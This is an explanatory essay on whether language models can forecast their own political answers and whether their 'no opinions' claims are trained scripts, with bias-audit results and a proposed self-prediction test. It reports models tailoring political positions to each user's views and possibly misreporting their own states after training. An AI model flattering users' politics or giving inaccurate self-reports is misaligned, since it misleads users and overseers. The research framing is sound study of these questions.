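# Whether language models can predict their own political answers, and what that shows about their claim to have no opinions

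## The claim to have no opinions and the lean that tests find

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text a small piece at a time. When a user asks one of these assistants about its politics, it often makes a no-opinion claim, a first-person statement that it holds no political or moral opinions. But the assistants' answers to political questionnaires tend to lean one way, usually left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a left lean in all six models tested, on each of three questionnaires.

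The assistants can also describe leans of this kind, at least when the question is about an AI system other than the one being asked. For its *AI Roundtable Poll*, the software vendor Opper puts the same question to several models and publishes their replies. The reply from Grok 4.1 Fast, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, classed the model as centrist and mentioned "the left-leaning tendencies observed in other LLMs like GPT or Claude". Another model's reply acknowledged that some people may perceive certain safety norms as leaning left or right, then described the model as "centrist in design".

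A model's statements about itself come from the same training as the rest of its output. It is therefore too early to conclude that the denial is simply false and that the model has the information needed to detect this, though that conclusion may be correct.

### How training shapes self-description

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes for political scientists the stages in which developers build an assistant. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in very large collections of text. It gains a great deal of knowledge, stored in the billions of numbers that make up the model, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with a similar question about Germany. To change this, developers use instruction tuning, in which they train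 the model on prompts paired with good replies. After a few thousand pairs, it starts to answer kinds of questions it has not seen before. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those ranked highly.

A political lean could enter at any of these points. The pre-training text contains many political arguments, whose mix of views may not match that of any electorate. The rankings depend on the raters' judgment and the developer's rulebook, and Timoneda stresses how subjective both are. Developers may also add a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) or filters that change an answer before the user sees it. An outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behavior.

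The same reasoning applies to the claim to have no opinions. Pre-training text contains many sentences in which people say what they think, and plenty of fiction and journalism about machines that don't think at all, so a model that has only been pre-trained could continue "As an AI, I..." either way. If the example replies in later training deny having opinions, or if raters prefer replies that do, the model will learn to deny having them, whether or not the denial is accurate. A model could equally claim opinions it doesn't have, merely because the people in its training text had them.

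### Denial and reticence

In one of the best-known early measurements, published in *Public Choice*, Motoki et al. (2023) found that ChatGPT was biased toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. Critics soon objected that the result flipped with the order of the questions, as AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* recounts. Motoki et al. also asked ChatGPT whether its training data leaned left or right, and it replied that it had no political ideology or bias. When they asked where it would sit on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, it replied that it had no personal beliefs or political opinions and so could not have a position there.

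The denial came from ChatGPT, but the questionnaire answers that showed the lean came from text-davinci-003, a different model in the same series as the one behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also unreliable about plainer facts. In reply to two consecutive questions about what model it was, it gave its size first as 774 million parameters and then as 175 billion. Those answers differ by a factor of more than two hundred, so its claim to have no opinions may not be reliable either.

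Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) note in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* that ChatGPT still says it holds no political views when a user asks directly. Opper's *What political stance is your model made to follow* includes more recent replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered that it does not "possess personal beliefs, political affiliations" and the like, and Grok 4.3 answered that its design follows no particular political stance. Gemini's reply is a claim to have no opinions, whereas Grok's describes only what xAI was aiming for, and a company can aim for neutrality without achieving it.

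Some assistants are now instructed to be reticent, which means declining to share an opinion without claiming to have none. The system prompt that Anthropic published in September 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5.1 tells Claude to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says that Claude "needn't deny having opinions, but can decline to share them", and compares this to the way anyone might hold back in a public or professional setting. A judge who won't discuss abortion over dinner has said nothing false, while a judge who says "I have no view on it" has made a claim that could be false. A measured political lean is therefore possible evidence against a model's denial that it has opinions, but it doesn't contradict a model that only declines to share them.

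From the outside, a policy of not taking positions can look much like an inability to take them. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users first revealed their politics in small talk, then asked one of six systems for its position on a topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. The study counted both declining to answer and answering without taking a position as refusals. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused every user, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else, and GPT took a position that matched the user's politics. All six systems went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that the systems hold back on politics because of a policy, not because they lack the capacity to take a position.

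That seems right about the restraint, but it is less informative about the denial. A system that tells one user it likes pineapple on pizza and tells the next it doesn't has shown that it is agreeable, which is not evidence that it has a preference of its own.

### How researchers measure a lean

A measured lean is the political direction of a model's answers to a stated set of questions, scored by a stated method, so it depends on both the questions and the method.

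The Political Compass has 62 statements, one of which is "The rich are too highly taxed." On the economic axis, where negative numbers mean left, strong disagreement with this statement scores −7, disagreement −5, agreement 0 and strong agreement +1. The economic coordinate is the sum of the points from all the statements, divided by 8, plus 0.38. Motoki et al. repeated the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the order each time, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

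Few people talk to an assistant in this way, so other researchers let the model write freely and have someone judge the text. Andrew Hall of Stanford and his coauthors asked ordinary users to judge it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a reply on the death penalty which argued that abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. The reply did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and users saw it as left-leaning. The lean lies partly in what the reply leaves out, which an agree-or-disagree item could not detect.

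### Two tests from 2026

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six models with questions that built on earlier work by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), an account in a Hungarian business daily, puts the number of questions at more than two dozen. Each answer had to fit in 30 words, with personalization off, and a reporter scored whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. One question concerned Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that freed companies and unions to spend on political campaigns. OpenAI's model backed revisiting the ruling, while other models gave more than one view. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists the overall results:

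| Model's developer | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Sean Westwood, who directs a polarization research lab at Dartmouth, told the *Post* that the tools on average do not give a truly neutral picture of policy debates, Business Today reported. The table supports that, though how far each model leans depends on what one counts. Mediaite called Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced. The two are level if one subtracts right-only answers from left-only ones, which leaves each with a surplus of seven points on the left. But Gemini gave both sides nearly every time, while Grok took a side in almost three quarters of its answers. On trans rights, for instance, Grok gave only the right-leaning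 position. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* interprets this as a sign of deliberate intervention, since it matches Musk's public stance.

The thirty-word limit also leaves little room for a second side, and OpenAI's model gives one-sided answers much less often without it. Some questions are an odd test of left-right bias. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered both sides. It is hard to see why a flat "no" should count as left-wing bias.

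The second test, from a team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, had quite different results. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) examined what six models write when people ask for help with a text, using the Swedish election of September 2026 as the setting. The team took 97 policy proposals from popular online voter guides, added 10 of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a press release or a tweet. They phrased every prompt in neutral, positive and negative versions, which gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. Human coders had not yet finished checking those labels.

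The scoring runs from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con". On the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, the neutral prompts drew 11 "only pro" texts from Grok 4.3, 1 "mostly pro", 25 neutral, 17 "mostly con" and 20 "only con", plus 3 refusals, which drop out. Grok's position is therefore

(2×11 + 1×1 + 0×25 − 1×17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.459.

The voter guides place the parties on the same scale. On this proposal, the Liberals (−1) are 0.54 away from Grok, the Social Democrats (−2) are 1.54 away, and the Left Party (+2) is 2.46 away. Each model's distance to a party is the average of these distances over the 97 proposals with known party positions.

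The Social Democrats were the nearest party for all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the conservative Moderates, and it differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma said that the models often end up toward the middle of Swedish politics.

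There are two reasons to be careful with "the middle". First, the parties' positions are all ±1 or ±2, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts, scoring 0, would be at least one point away from every party on every proposal. It would come out nearest to the party with the mildest positions, even if its texts did not favor that party. Second, the neutral prompts are not always neutral. One example is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already favors one side. This may help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals.

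Still, OpenAI's model was the most one-sided of the six in the *Post*'s American test but the most balanced in the Swedish one, with mostly neutral texts on 77 of 107 proposals. The model versions may have differed, and the tests differed in language, answer length and how they measured lean. The measure alone could make a large difference. Bruinsma and colleagues point to a similar writing test in the United States, where all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Lean depends on the test, so if OpenAI's model called itself balanced, it would be roughly right about its Swedish essays and wrong about its thirty-word answers to the *Post*.

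### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers cannot check a model's answer to "Do you lean left?" because the question has no single right answer. They can instead ask the model how it would answer one particular test item and compare that forecast with its object-level answer, the reply it gives when asked the item itself. The forecast is a self-prediction if the model makes it in a separate conversation, where it cannot see the real answer and copy it.

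The wording of the request may affect the answer. A first-person question addresses the model as "you", as in "Would you agree that the rich are too highly taxed?" A third-person question refers to a model by name ("How would Grok 4.3 answer?") or to AI assistants in general. Grok's reply in the Opper poll described Grok as centrist and its rivals as left-leaning. These descriptions concern different systems, so they don't contradict each other. To find a real mismatch, one would have to put both kinds of question about the same model and the same item.

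Even a correct self-prediction may show very little. Researchers and newspapers have reported for years that chatbots lean left, and a model that has picked this up from its training text could predict many of its own answers the way a well-read outsider would. The model would differ from that outsider if it had privileged access, which is information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence about its behavior lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example: you know whether you are hungry without watching yourself eat, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement.

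They also recount a case in which a model seemed to have such access but probably did not. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a language model could correctly name its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Song and colleagues then found that the model tended to report a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

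A cross-prediction is one model's forecast of a different model's answers. The temperature case shows why a self-prediction needs to be compared with a cross-prediction. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for political answers.

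## Three readings of a model that denies a lean it can predict

Suppose a model predicts that an AI assistant would disagree with "The rich are too highly taxed", and it does disagree when asked directly, but it denies having any political opinions. On the suppressed-knowledge reading, the model has information about its own lean, and training taught it to deny having one. On the general-knowledge reading, it has learned from text how AI assistants tend to answer and has no special information about itself. On the nothing-settled reading, its answers shift so much with wording and audience that it has no settled position to report, which would make "I have no opinions" roughly true.

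Defenders of these three readings have mostly written about consciousness, preferences or behavior under pressure, so their arguments may not always hold for politics.

### Suppressed knowledge

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) makes this case most directly. The study covers 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each began with a request for a creative-writing prompt that the model would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then wrote the piece and answered a survey about what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of the opening replies, and denial rose to 18 percent in the surveys. For GPT-5.1, denial rose from 5 percent to 85 percent.

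In DeTure's view, a model that picks one prompt over another and then says it has no preferences is misreporting its own behavior. DeTure compares it to an employee whose company has used rewards to train them to deny having opinions about their work. Anyone who found this out would conclude that the company had tampered with the employee's ability to report their opinions, not that the employee had none, and would trust the employee's other statements about themselves less.

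Some experimental evidence supports the idea that training can hide a real ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models learn in training to deny internal states, and that this habit suppresses correct detection of those states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspection exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

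But the employee analogy assumes the point in dispute. We have good reason to think employees have opinions about their work, whatever they say. A model will supply a writing prompt if asked, so its choice is weak evidence that it prefers that prompt to others. The political case is arguably stronger, because a measured lean appears over many questions and many runs. DeTure's results also show how much the denials depend on context. When the model had not denied having preferences at the start of a conversation, it denied them in 9.8 percent of surveys if it had chosen a prompt about consciousness, and in 16.2 percent if it had chosen something else.

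### General knowledge

On this reading, the model forecasts its own answers as any well-read outsider would, and it is right wherever those answers are typical of chatbots. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, argue that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, not a model of themselves. As part of their test, they asked models about AI assistants in general as well as about "you", and the forecasts were about as accurate in both cases.

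Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), who ran the experiment on sampling temperature, argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that an accurate self-report isn't enough to show introspection. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else in the room. For Song and colleagues, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that learned about its lean from news coverage doesn't meet this standard, because an outsider could learn the same thing just as reliably from the same coverage.

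On this reading, the model denies a lean because a question about "you" resembles the example conversations in which an assistant says it has no opinions, and the model continues the text in the same way. A question about assistants in general resembles journalism and research, so the model answers it the way such writing usually does. Nothing forces it to connect the two answers.

People can also fail to make such a connection. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper may know that the shopper with the torn sack of sugar is making a mess, but not think "I am making a mess" because they don't realize they are that shopper. A model could similarly have learned that assistants of its kind lean left without applying this to the "I" in its own replies.

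General knowledge about typical assistants is less useful for predicting a model's answers on departure items, the questions that the tested model answers differently from most other models. If a model correctly predicts its own answers to these questions and an equally well-informed outsider cannot, then what the model has read about typical assistants does not explain its success.

### Nothing settled to report

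People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recounts a landmark 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues had little correlation with their answers months later. Many seemed to have no stable attitude for the survey to measure. Later work by Jon Krosnick suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. One of these respondents could truthfully have said "I don't really have a view on that", even after answering the survey question.

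Language models may resemble these respondents. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that models generally mimic the political leanings their input implies. Given a description of a person's background, GPT-3 could predict how similar people vote. In Timoneda's conversations, GPT's position on abortion matched each user's politics.

Statements that models make about themselves can be just as changeable. When Šekrst asked a small version of OLMo 2 "Are you conscious?", it said no in 23 of 25 replies. When the prompt asked for one word and no hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times. Told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life 24 times out of 25, with details such as walks by the river. If a model's claims about its politics varied this much, neither "I have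 no opinions" nor "I lean left" would be a reliable report. Larger models with more training may be more consistent, but Šekrst didn't test them.

However, *Language Model Behavior* also notes that some political stances are more probable than others before the context has had any effect. Such a model would resemble a dinner guest who agrees with whoever is at the table, but leans left when nobody else has spoken. You could predict the guest's remarks quite well if you knew the company. It would still be fair to say that the guest has no settled politics, but not that the guest has no lean at all.

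Different readings can also be true of the same model on different questions. It might answer questions about taxes the same way every time but have no consistent answer about the euro.

### Whether a disposition to answer is an opinion

Even a perfectly steady lean might not amount to holding opinions. A lean is a disposition to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. Some philosophers think beliefs are also dispositions, but much broader ones. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, quotes Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person will say so if asked, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) says that anyone who applies this view of belief to an AI system has to look at the system's whole set of dispositions.

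A tendency to tick "disagree" on a tax question would count as a belief about taxes only if it came with other tendencies, such as drawing the same conclusion in a budget summary or objecting when a user asserts the opposite. OpenAI's models were one-sided in the *Washington Post*'s test but mostly neutral on Swedish policy, which shows how narrow a lean can be.

Other theories of belief lead to different conclusions. Representationalists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), think that believing something involves having an internal representation of it that plays the right role in thought. The entry describes a chess program that nearly always tries to bring its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents a rule to do so. The tendency emerges from its other strategies. A political lean could emerge similarly from thousands of small effects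 of training, without the model representing any political position.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs more readily. For Daniel Dennett, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it captures a pattern in its behavior that would otherwise be hard to predict. Dennett accepts that a sophisticated enough chess machine would have beliefs in this sense. A language model presumably would too, if attributing to it the belief that the rich should pay more tax helped us predict its essays and advice as well as its questionnaire answers.

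Whether a model has opinions may also depend on how long a view has to last. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses an argument that a system can have beliefs only if it can change them in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but it can take in new information within a conversation, so it might have temporary beliefs without having lasting ones. A user who talks a model out of its answer on rent control hasn't changed what it will tell the next user. This leaves it unclear whether the original answer was an opinion that resists change or no opinion at all.

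Dennett also separates opinions from beliefs. The guest post *if you want my opinion* (2007) describes an opinion in his sense as "a reflective personal commitment to the truth of a sentence". People often form one only because someone has asked, and much of human behavior doesn't involve such commitments. By this definition, a model could have something like political beliefs and truthfully say that it has no political opinions.

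Few users will have this definition in mind. Someone who hears "I have no political opinions" will probably take it to mean that the model's answers don't favor a side, and a measured lean is good evidence that they do. The statement can therefore mislead users even if it is philosophically defensible.

### From the mismatch to a trained script

It is tempting to go straight from a model's accurate forecasts to the conclusion that its denial is a script. Written out, the inference goes like this:

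1. The model correctly predicts the political answers of AI assistants described from the outside, and these match its own answers.
2. It therefore has the information that it leans a certain way.
3. Asked about itself, it says that it has no political opinions.
4. A lean is a set of opinions, so the denial is false.
5. A speaker who has information that contradicts a statement would not make the statement unless someone had trained or told them to.
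6. The denial is therefore a trained script, and the model knows better.

Researchers can observe the model's forecasts and its denial, but the other steps in the argument are open to question. Correct forecasts about assistants do not show that the model has applied the information to itself, just as a shopper can follow a trail of spilled sugar without realizing that it comes from his own cart. Treating a lean as a set of opinions also takes a side in the dispute about what counts as a belief.

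The assumption about speakers fails even for people. Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her, and she is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when another student does. Juliet may know all this about herself. She could predict her reactions accurately and still sincerely deny, without anyone having told her what to say, that she thinks black people are less intelligent.

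Philosophers disagree about whether Juliet's considered judgment or her behavior shows what she believes. Schwitzgebel thinks both answers are too simple, and that a careful observer should describe in detail how she tends to judge and react. This seems like a good way to describe language models too. But Juliet reached her judgment by weighing evidence, and we have no comparable reason to think that a model's denial is based on examining anything.

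The conclusion also combines three questions: whether training produced the denial, whether the denial is false, and whether the model represents it as false. A receptionist might follow an instruction to tell every salesman that the manager is out. The statement is still true on days when the manager is out. When it is false, a receptionist who works in a different building may not know.

**Was the denial trained?** A trained denial is a no-opinion claim that a model produces because training rewarded it, whether or not it is true. Researchers can best look for one in the training process, without using the model's forecasts. Šekrst searched for the sentence "I don't have personal opinions" in several collections of text. It never occurred in the Pile, a pre-training collection of 383 billion tokens, but occurred about 224 times per billion tokens in the example conversations used to tune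 OLMo 2. This is strong evidence that OLMo 2 learned the phrase from those conversations. The developers of most commercial assistants do not publish the data needed for the same check.

A denial of opinions that comes from training could still be correct. Lindsey points out that a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because training taught it to, without having inspected its own design. But a trained denial is not good evidence. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) argues, about feelings, that if training rewards a model for denying a property, the denial cannot show that the model lacks it. Šekrst adds that the same applies to claims that training has encouraged a model to make, and that a report shaped by training may still be true. Discounting the denial therefore leaves the question as open as it was before anyone asked the model,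 and does not count in favor of hidden opinions.

**Does the model represent the denial as false?** If it does, the denial is close to a lie, but this is the hardest of the three readings to establish. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes between a model knowing something and people being able to learn it by using the model. The second requires only that the model store the information, which need not amount to knowledge or belief. A model may therefore contain everything needed to predict its own lean without representing "I have no opinions" as false when it says this.

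The full suppressed-knowledge reading is correct only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The general-knowledge reading requires only that the model learned to deny having a lean, whether or not the denial is true. If the model has no settled political opinions, its denial can be both a product of training and roughly true.

### How much the mismatch proves

An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the observation's probability if the first explanation is true by its probability if the second is true.

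Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with suppressed knowledge of its lean has a 0.9 probability of accurately predicting assistants' political answers while denying that it leans itself. A model with only general knowledge would do this too, because it has read about chatbots and learned the standard denial, so suppose its probability is also 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so someone who thought the two readings equally likely before seeing this result should still think so. Repeating the result on a thousand more questions wouldn't help if it is equally likely under both readings each time.

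Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the same problem about an experiment by Lindsey, which tested whether Claude models could notice when a researcher had inserted a concept into their internal activity. Whenever a concept had been inserted, the model's activity had been altered and its current state was also unusual, so a correct answer could not show which of the two the model had detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, and the open models they tested often mistook these for insertions.

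For political answers, departure items can do a similar job. Researchers can find them with a consensus baseline, a forecast of one model's answers taken from how other models answer. Suppose that under suppressed knowledge there is a 0.7 chance that the model predicts its own answers to these items better than other models can. The figure is below 1 partly because training that suppresses the answer to "Do you lean left?" might spoil the forecasts as well. Under general knowledge the chance is 0.1, to allow for luck or a flaw in the test. The ratio is now 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. If the two readings started out equally likely, finding the advantage raises the probability of suppressed knowledge to

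(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.35 / 0.40 = 87.5%.

Finding no advantage would lower the probability of suppressed knowledge from 50 percent to 25 percent, because that result has a 0.3 chance under suppressed knowledge and a 0.9 chance under the alternative. Someone who gave suppressed knowledge a 10 percent chance at the start would reach only about 44 percent after a positive result. If the nothing-settled reading is included, with an equal starting probability and a 0.3 chance of producing the advantage, a positive result would put suppressed knowledge at about 64 percent.

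A departure item is a better test if nobody has written about the departure. Grok gave only the right-leaning position on trans rights in the *Post*'s test, so a forecast based on typical assistants would have been wrong. But Grok's politics are famous, and a model could predict the answer correctly because it had read about them.

Even a clear advantage would show only that the model has some access to how it will answer. It would not show that training is suppressing anything. Singh and colleagues note that an earlier success at self-prediction could have come from the model simulating its own response. A model that did this with a tax question might forecast its answer correctly without having any stored information about its politics for the denial to contradict. That is why other tests have to vary the wording, the lean or the denial itself:

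| Test | Suppressed knowledge | General knowledge | Nothing settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare self-prediction with cross-prediction on departure items | Self-prediction is more accurate | No advantage; wrong forecasts resemble a typical assistant's answers | Any advantage is small and disappears when the wording changes |
| Ask about "you", then about AI assistants in general | The answers differ, and forecasts about "you" capture departures that the general ones miss, unless the denial blocks them | Forecasts are equally accurate, apart from a possible bias in the model's favor | Rewording either question changes the answer about as much as changing its subject |
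| Train the model to lean another way, without describing the new lean to it | Forecasts follow the new lean | Forecasts stay close to the reputation of assistants in general | Forecasts and answers follow the new lean only in some contexts |
| Reword the political questions or change the apparent audience | Answers keep their direction | Either result is possible | Answers often change direction |
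| Weaken the trained denial | The model reports its lean, and its forecasts may improve | The model may claim opinions, but its forecasts do not improve | The model may claim opinions, but which ones depends on the prompt |

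## How a self-prediction test on political questions is run and scored

Researchers could adapt an existing self-prediction test that covers other kinds of answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used number sequences, half-finished sentences, exam questions and small ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a business can raise its prices. Option A is to do so, and option B is not to, because that would be unfair to customers. The model picks one, then sees the same dilemma in a separate conversation and has to say whether it chose the more wealth-seeking option. Researchers could turn this into a political self-prediction test by replacing the business decision with a tax question and "wealth-seeking" with "redistributive".

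### Choosing items and recording answers

A suitable item has two options and a political direction that few people would dispute, such as whether the government should raise taxes on high incomes to pay for larger child benefits. Short answers are also easier to predict. When Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of a character in their story, most did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A writing test like the Swedish one would therefore be hard to start with.

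The researcher then needs to find out how the model answers each item. One reply isn't enough, because a model may favor whichever option comes first or tend to agree with any statement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that agree-or-disagree questions can measure the tendency to agree, called acquiescence. If "agree" is the left-wing answer to 80 of 100 statements, a model that agrees with everything will look very left-wing.

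Reversed statements help to expose the habit. For each policy statement, *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) adds three paraphrases, a negated version and a statement of the opposite policy. A model that agrees with the original should agree with the paraphrases and disagree with the negation and the opposite. Option order is simpler to deal with. When a question asks for a comparison, Blandfort and Pawar swap the two options in half of their runs.

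Three wordings, two option orders and ten samples of each would give 60 answers per item. The researcher can record the majority answer or the rate at which the model picks each option. Binder and colleagues mostly used one answer at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable reply. This takes little compute, but it gives the same result for a model that is split 51 to 49 as for one that is split 99 to 1. Since wording can shift political scores, the rates are worth recording.

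### Asking for a property of the answer

The researcher opens a new conversation for the forecast. The request might begin "Suppose you were asked the following question", give the item in full, and end "Would you have chosen the more redistributive option? Answer only yes or no."

The test asks the model to predict a property of its answer, such as whether it would choose the more redistributive option. Asking "What would you answer?" would be simpler but would test very little because, as Binder and colleagues point out, the model could ignore everything before the item and just answer it. The forecast would then match the answer because the model had answered the same question twice. Predicting a property requires at least one more step, since "yes, the more redistributive one" isn't one of the item's options.

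The extra step is small, and a model could easily take it in writing. If it may reason before replying, it can write that it would support the tax and that supporting the tax is more redistributive. Its forecast is then just its object-level answer with a label added. Binder and colleagues therefore allowed no written reasoning before a forecast. Many current assistants reason by default, so a researcher would have to turn reasoning off where possible. The object-level answers need the same setting, because Blandfort and Pawar found that turning reasoning on can change a model's behavior as well as its forecasts.

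The researcher can also ask about the opposite property, such as whether the model would have chosen the option that leaves more to the market. This helps because training to deny political views might lead a model to reply "no" to every question about its politics. Blandfort and Pawar saw something similar on a test of misuse under pressure, where every model gave the same flat denial about itself in every situation. A model that chooses the less redistributive option on 60 of 100 items would score 60 percent by always replying "no" to the question about redistribution, without predicting anything. If the researcher asks both questions about every item, always replying "no" scores exactly 50 percent and is easy to spot.

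### Forecasts for comparison

A model's self-predictions must at least be more accurate than always guessing its most common answer. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that completes number sequences with an even number 80 percent of the time. Always guessing "even" would be right 80 percent of the time, so self-predictions that are no more accurate than that fail.

For politics this standard could be quite high, because a lean is itself a tendency to give one kind of answer. An assistant that picks the redistributive option on 70 of 100 items can predict its answers with 70 percent accuracy using only the information that it usually picks that option. This would still be interesting in a model that denies having a lean, but it wouldn't show that the model can identify the exceptions.

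The consensus baseline is usually harder to beat. The researcher asks several other models the same questions and uses the majority answer to each as the forecast. This group should exclude models closely related to the tested one, since they may give the same unusual answers. Blandfort and Pawar, for example, exclude versions of the same model with a different reasoning setting.

The third comparison is with a cross-trained model. The researcher trains the tested model on many examples of its own answers, trains a second model on the same examples, and then has both forecast the tested model's answers to new items. If the tested model has privileged access, it should do better than the second model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made this comparison with two small models and found that the tested model did not do better.

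For this comparison, Binder and colleagues trained each model in a pair to predict both itself and the other, so that neither could win merely by being more capable. Training also slightly changes how a model behaves, so both forecasters had to predict the trained version of the tested model rather than the original.

Binder and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples, and no political questionnaire is nearly that long. A political test would therefore have to train the model mostly on other kinds of question and keep the political items for the test itself. Training also made models answer most of the hypothetical questions that they would previously have refused. The trained copy might therefore no longer claim to have no opinions, which is the claim being tested, so a researcher should ask it about its opinions again after training.

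Lindsey describes an objection to the work of Binder and colleagues: models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. The fairest second model is therefore one as similar as possible to the tested model, perhaps another from the same developer.

Outsiders' forecasts also tend to reflect their own answers. Blandfort and Pawar showed models exact exam questions and asked them to predict how a named model would do. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.28 with the forecaster's own results, but only 0.21 with the named model's results. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) On a political test, an outsider with typical views might miss a departure item because it had, in effect, given its own answer. Training the outsider on examples of the tested model's answers should reduce this problem, but may not remove it.

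### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 items with two options each, and the tested model gives the same answer as most other models on 85 of them. The numbers of correct forecasts below are invented.

| Forecast | 85 items where the model matches the consensus | 15 departure items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus baseline | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Self-prediction | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| Cross-prediction | 78 | 6 | 84 |

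The consensus baseline misses every departure item by definition. Self-prediction beats cross-prediction by three items, all of them departures.

An exact paired test gives the probability that luck alone would produce a lead like this. Items that both forecasters got right, or both got wrong, can't show which is better, so only the items on which they differ count. Suppose the three extra hits are the only such items. If neither forecaster were really better, each of the three would be like a coin toss, and the probability of all three going the same way is

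p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

A result this one-sided would occur by chance in a quarter of tests, and this is the most favorable case for a three-item lead. If self-prediction had won five items and lost two, p would be 0.45. With no losses, it would need at least six wins for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The departure scores aren't very impressive by themselves, since tossing a coin would get 7 or 8 of the 15 right on average. A forecaster that always predicted against the consensus would get all 15 right but the other 85 wrong, so the researcher has to report both sets of items. In the example, the self-predictions went against the consensus 16 times and were right on 9 of them, while the cross-predictions did so 13 times and were right on 6.

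To find out how many items would be enough, suppose the true accuracies on departure items are 60 percent for self-prediction and 40 percent for cross-prediction, as in the example. The researcher wants 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the 5 percent significance level. The usual approximation for two unpaired groups gives

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97.

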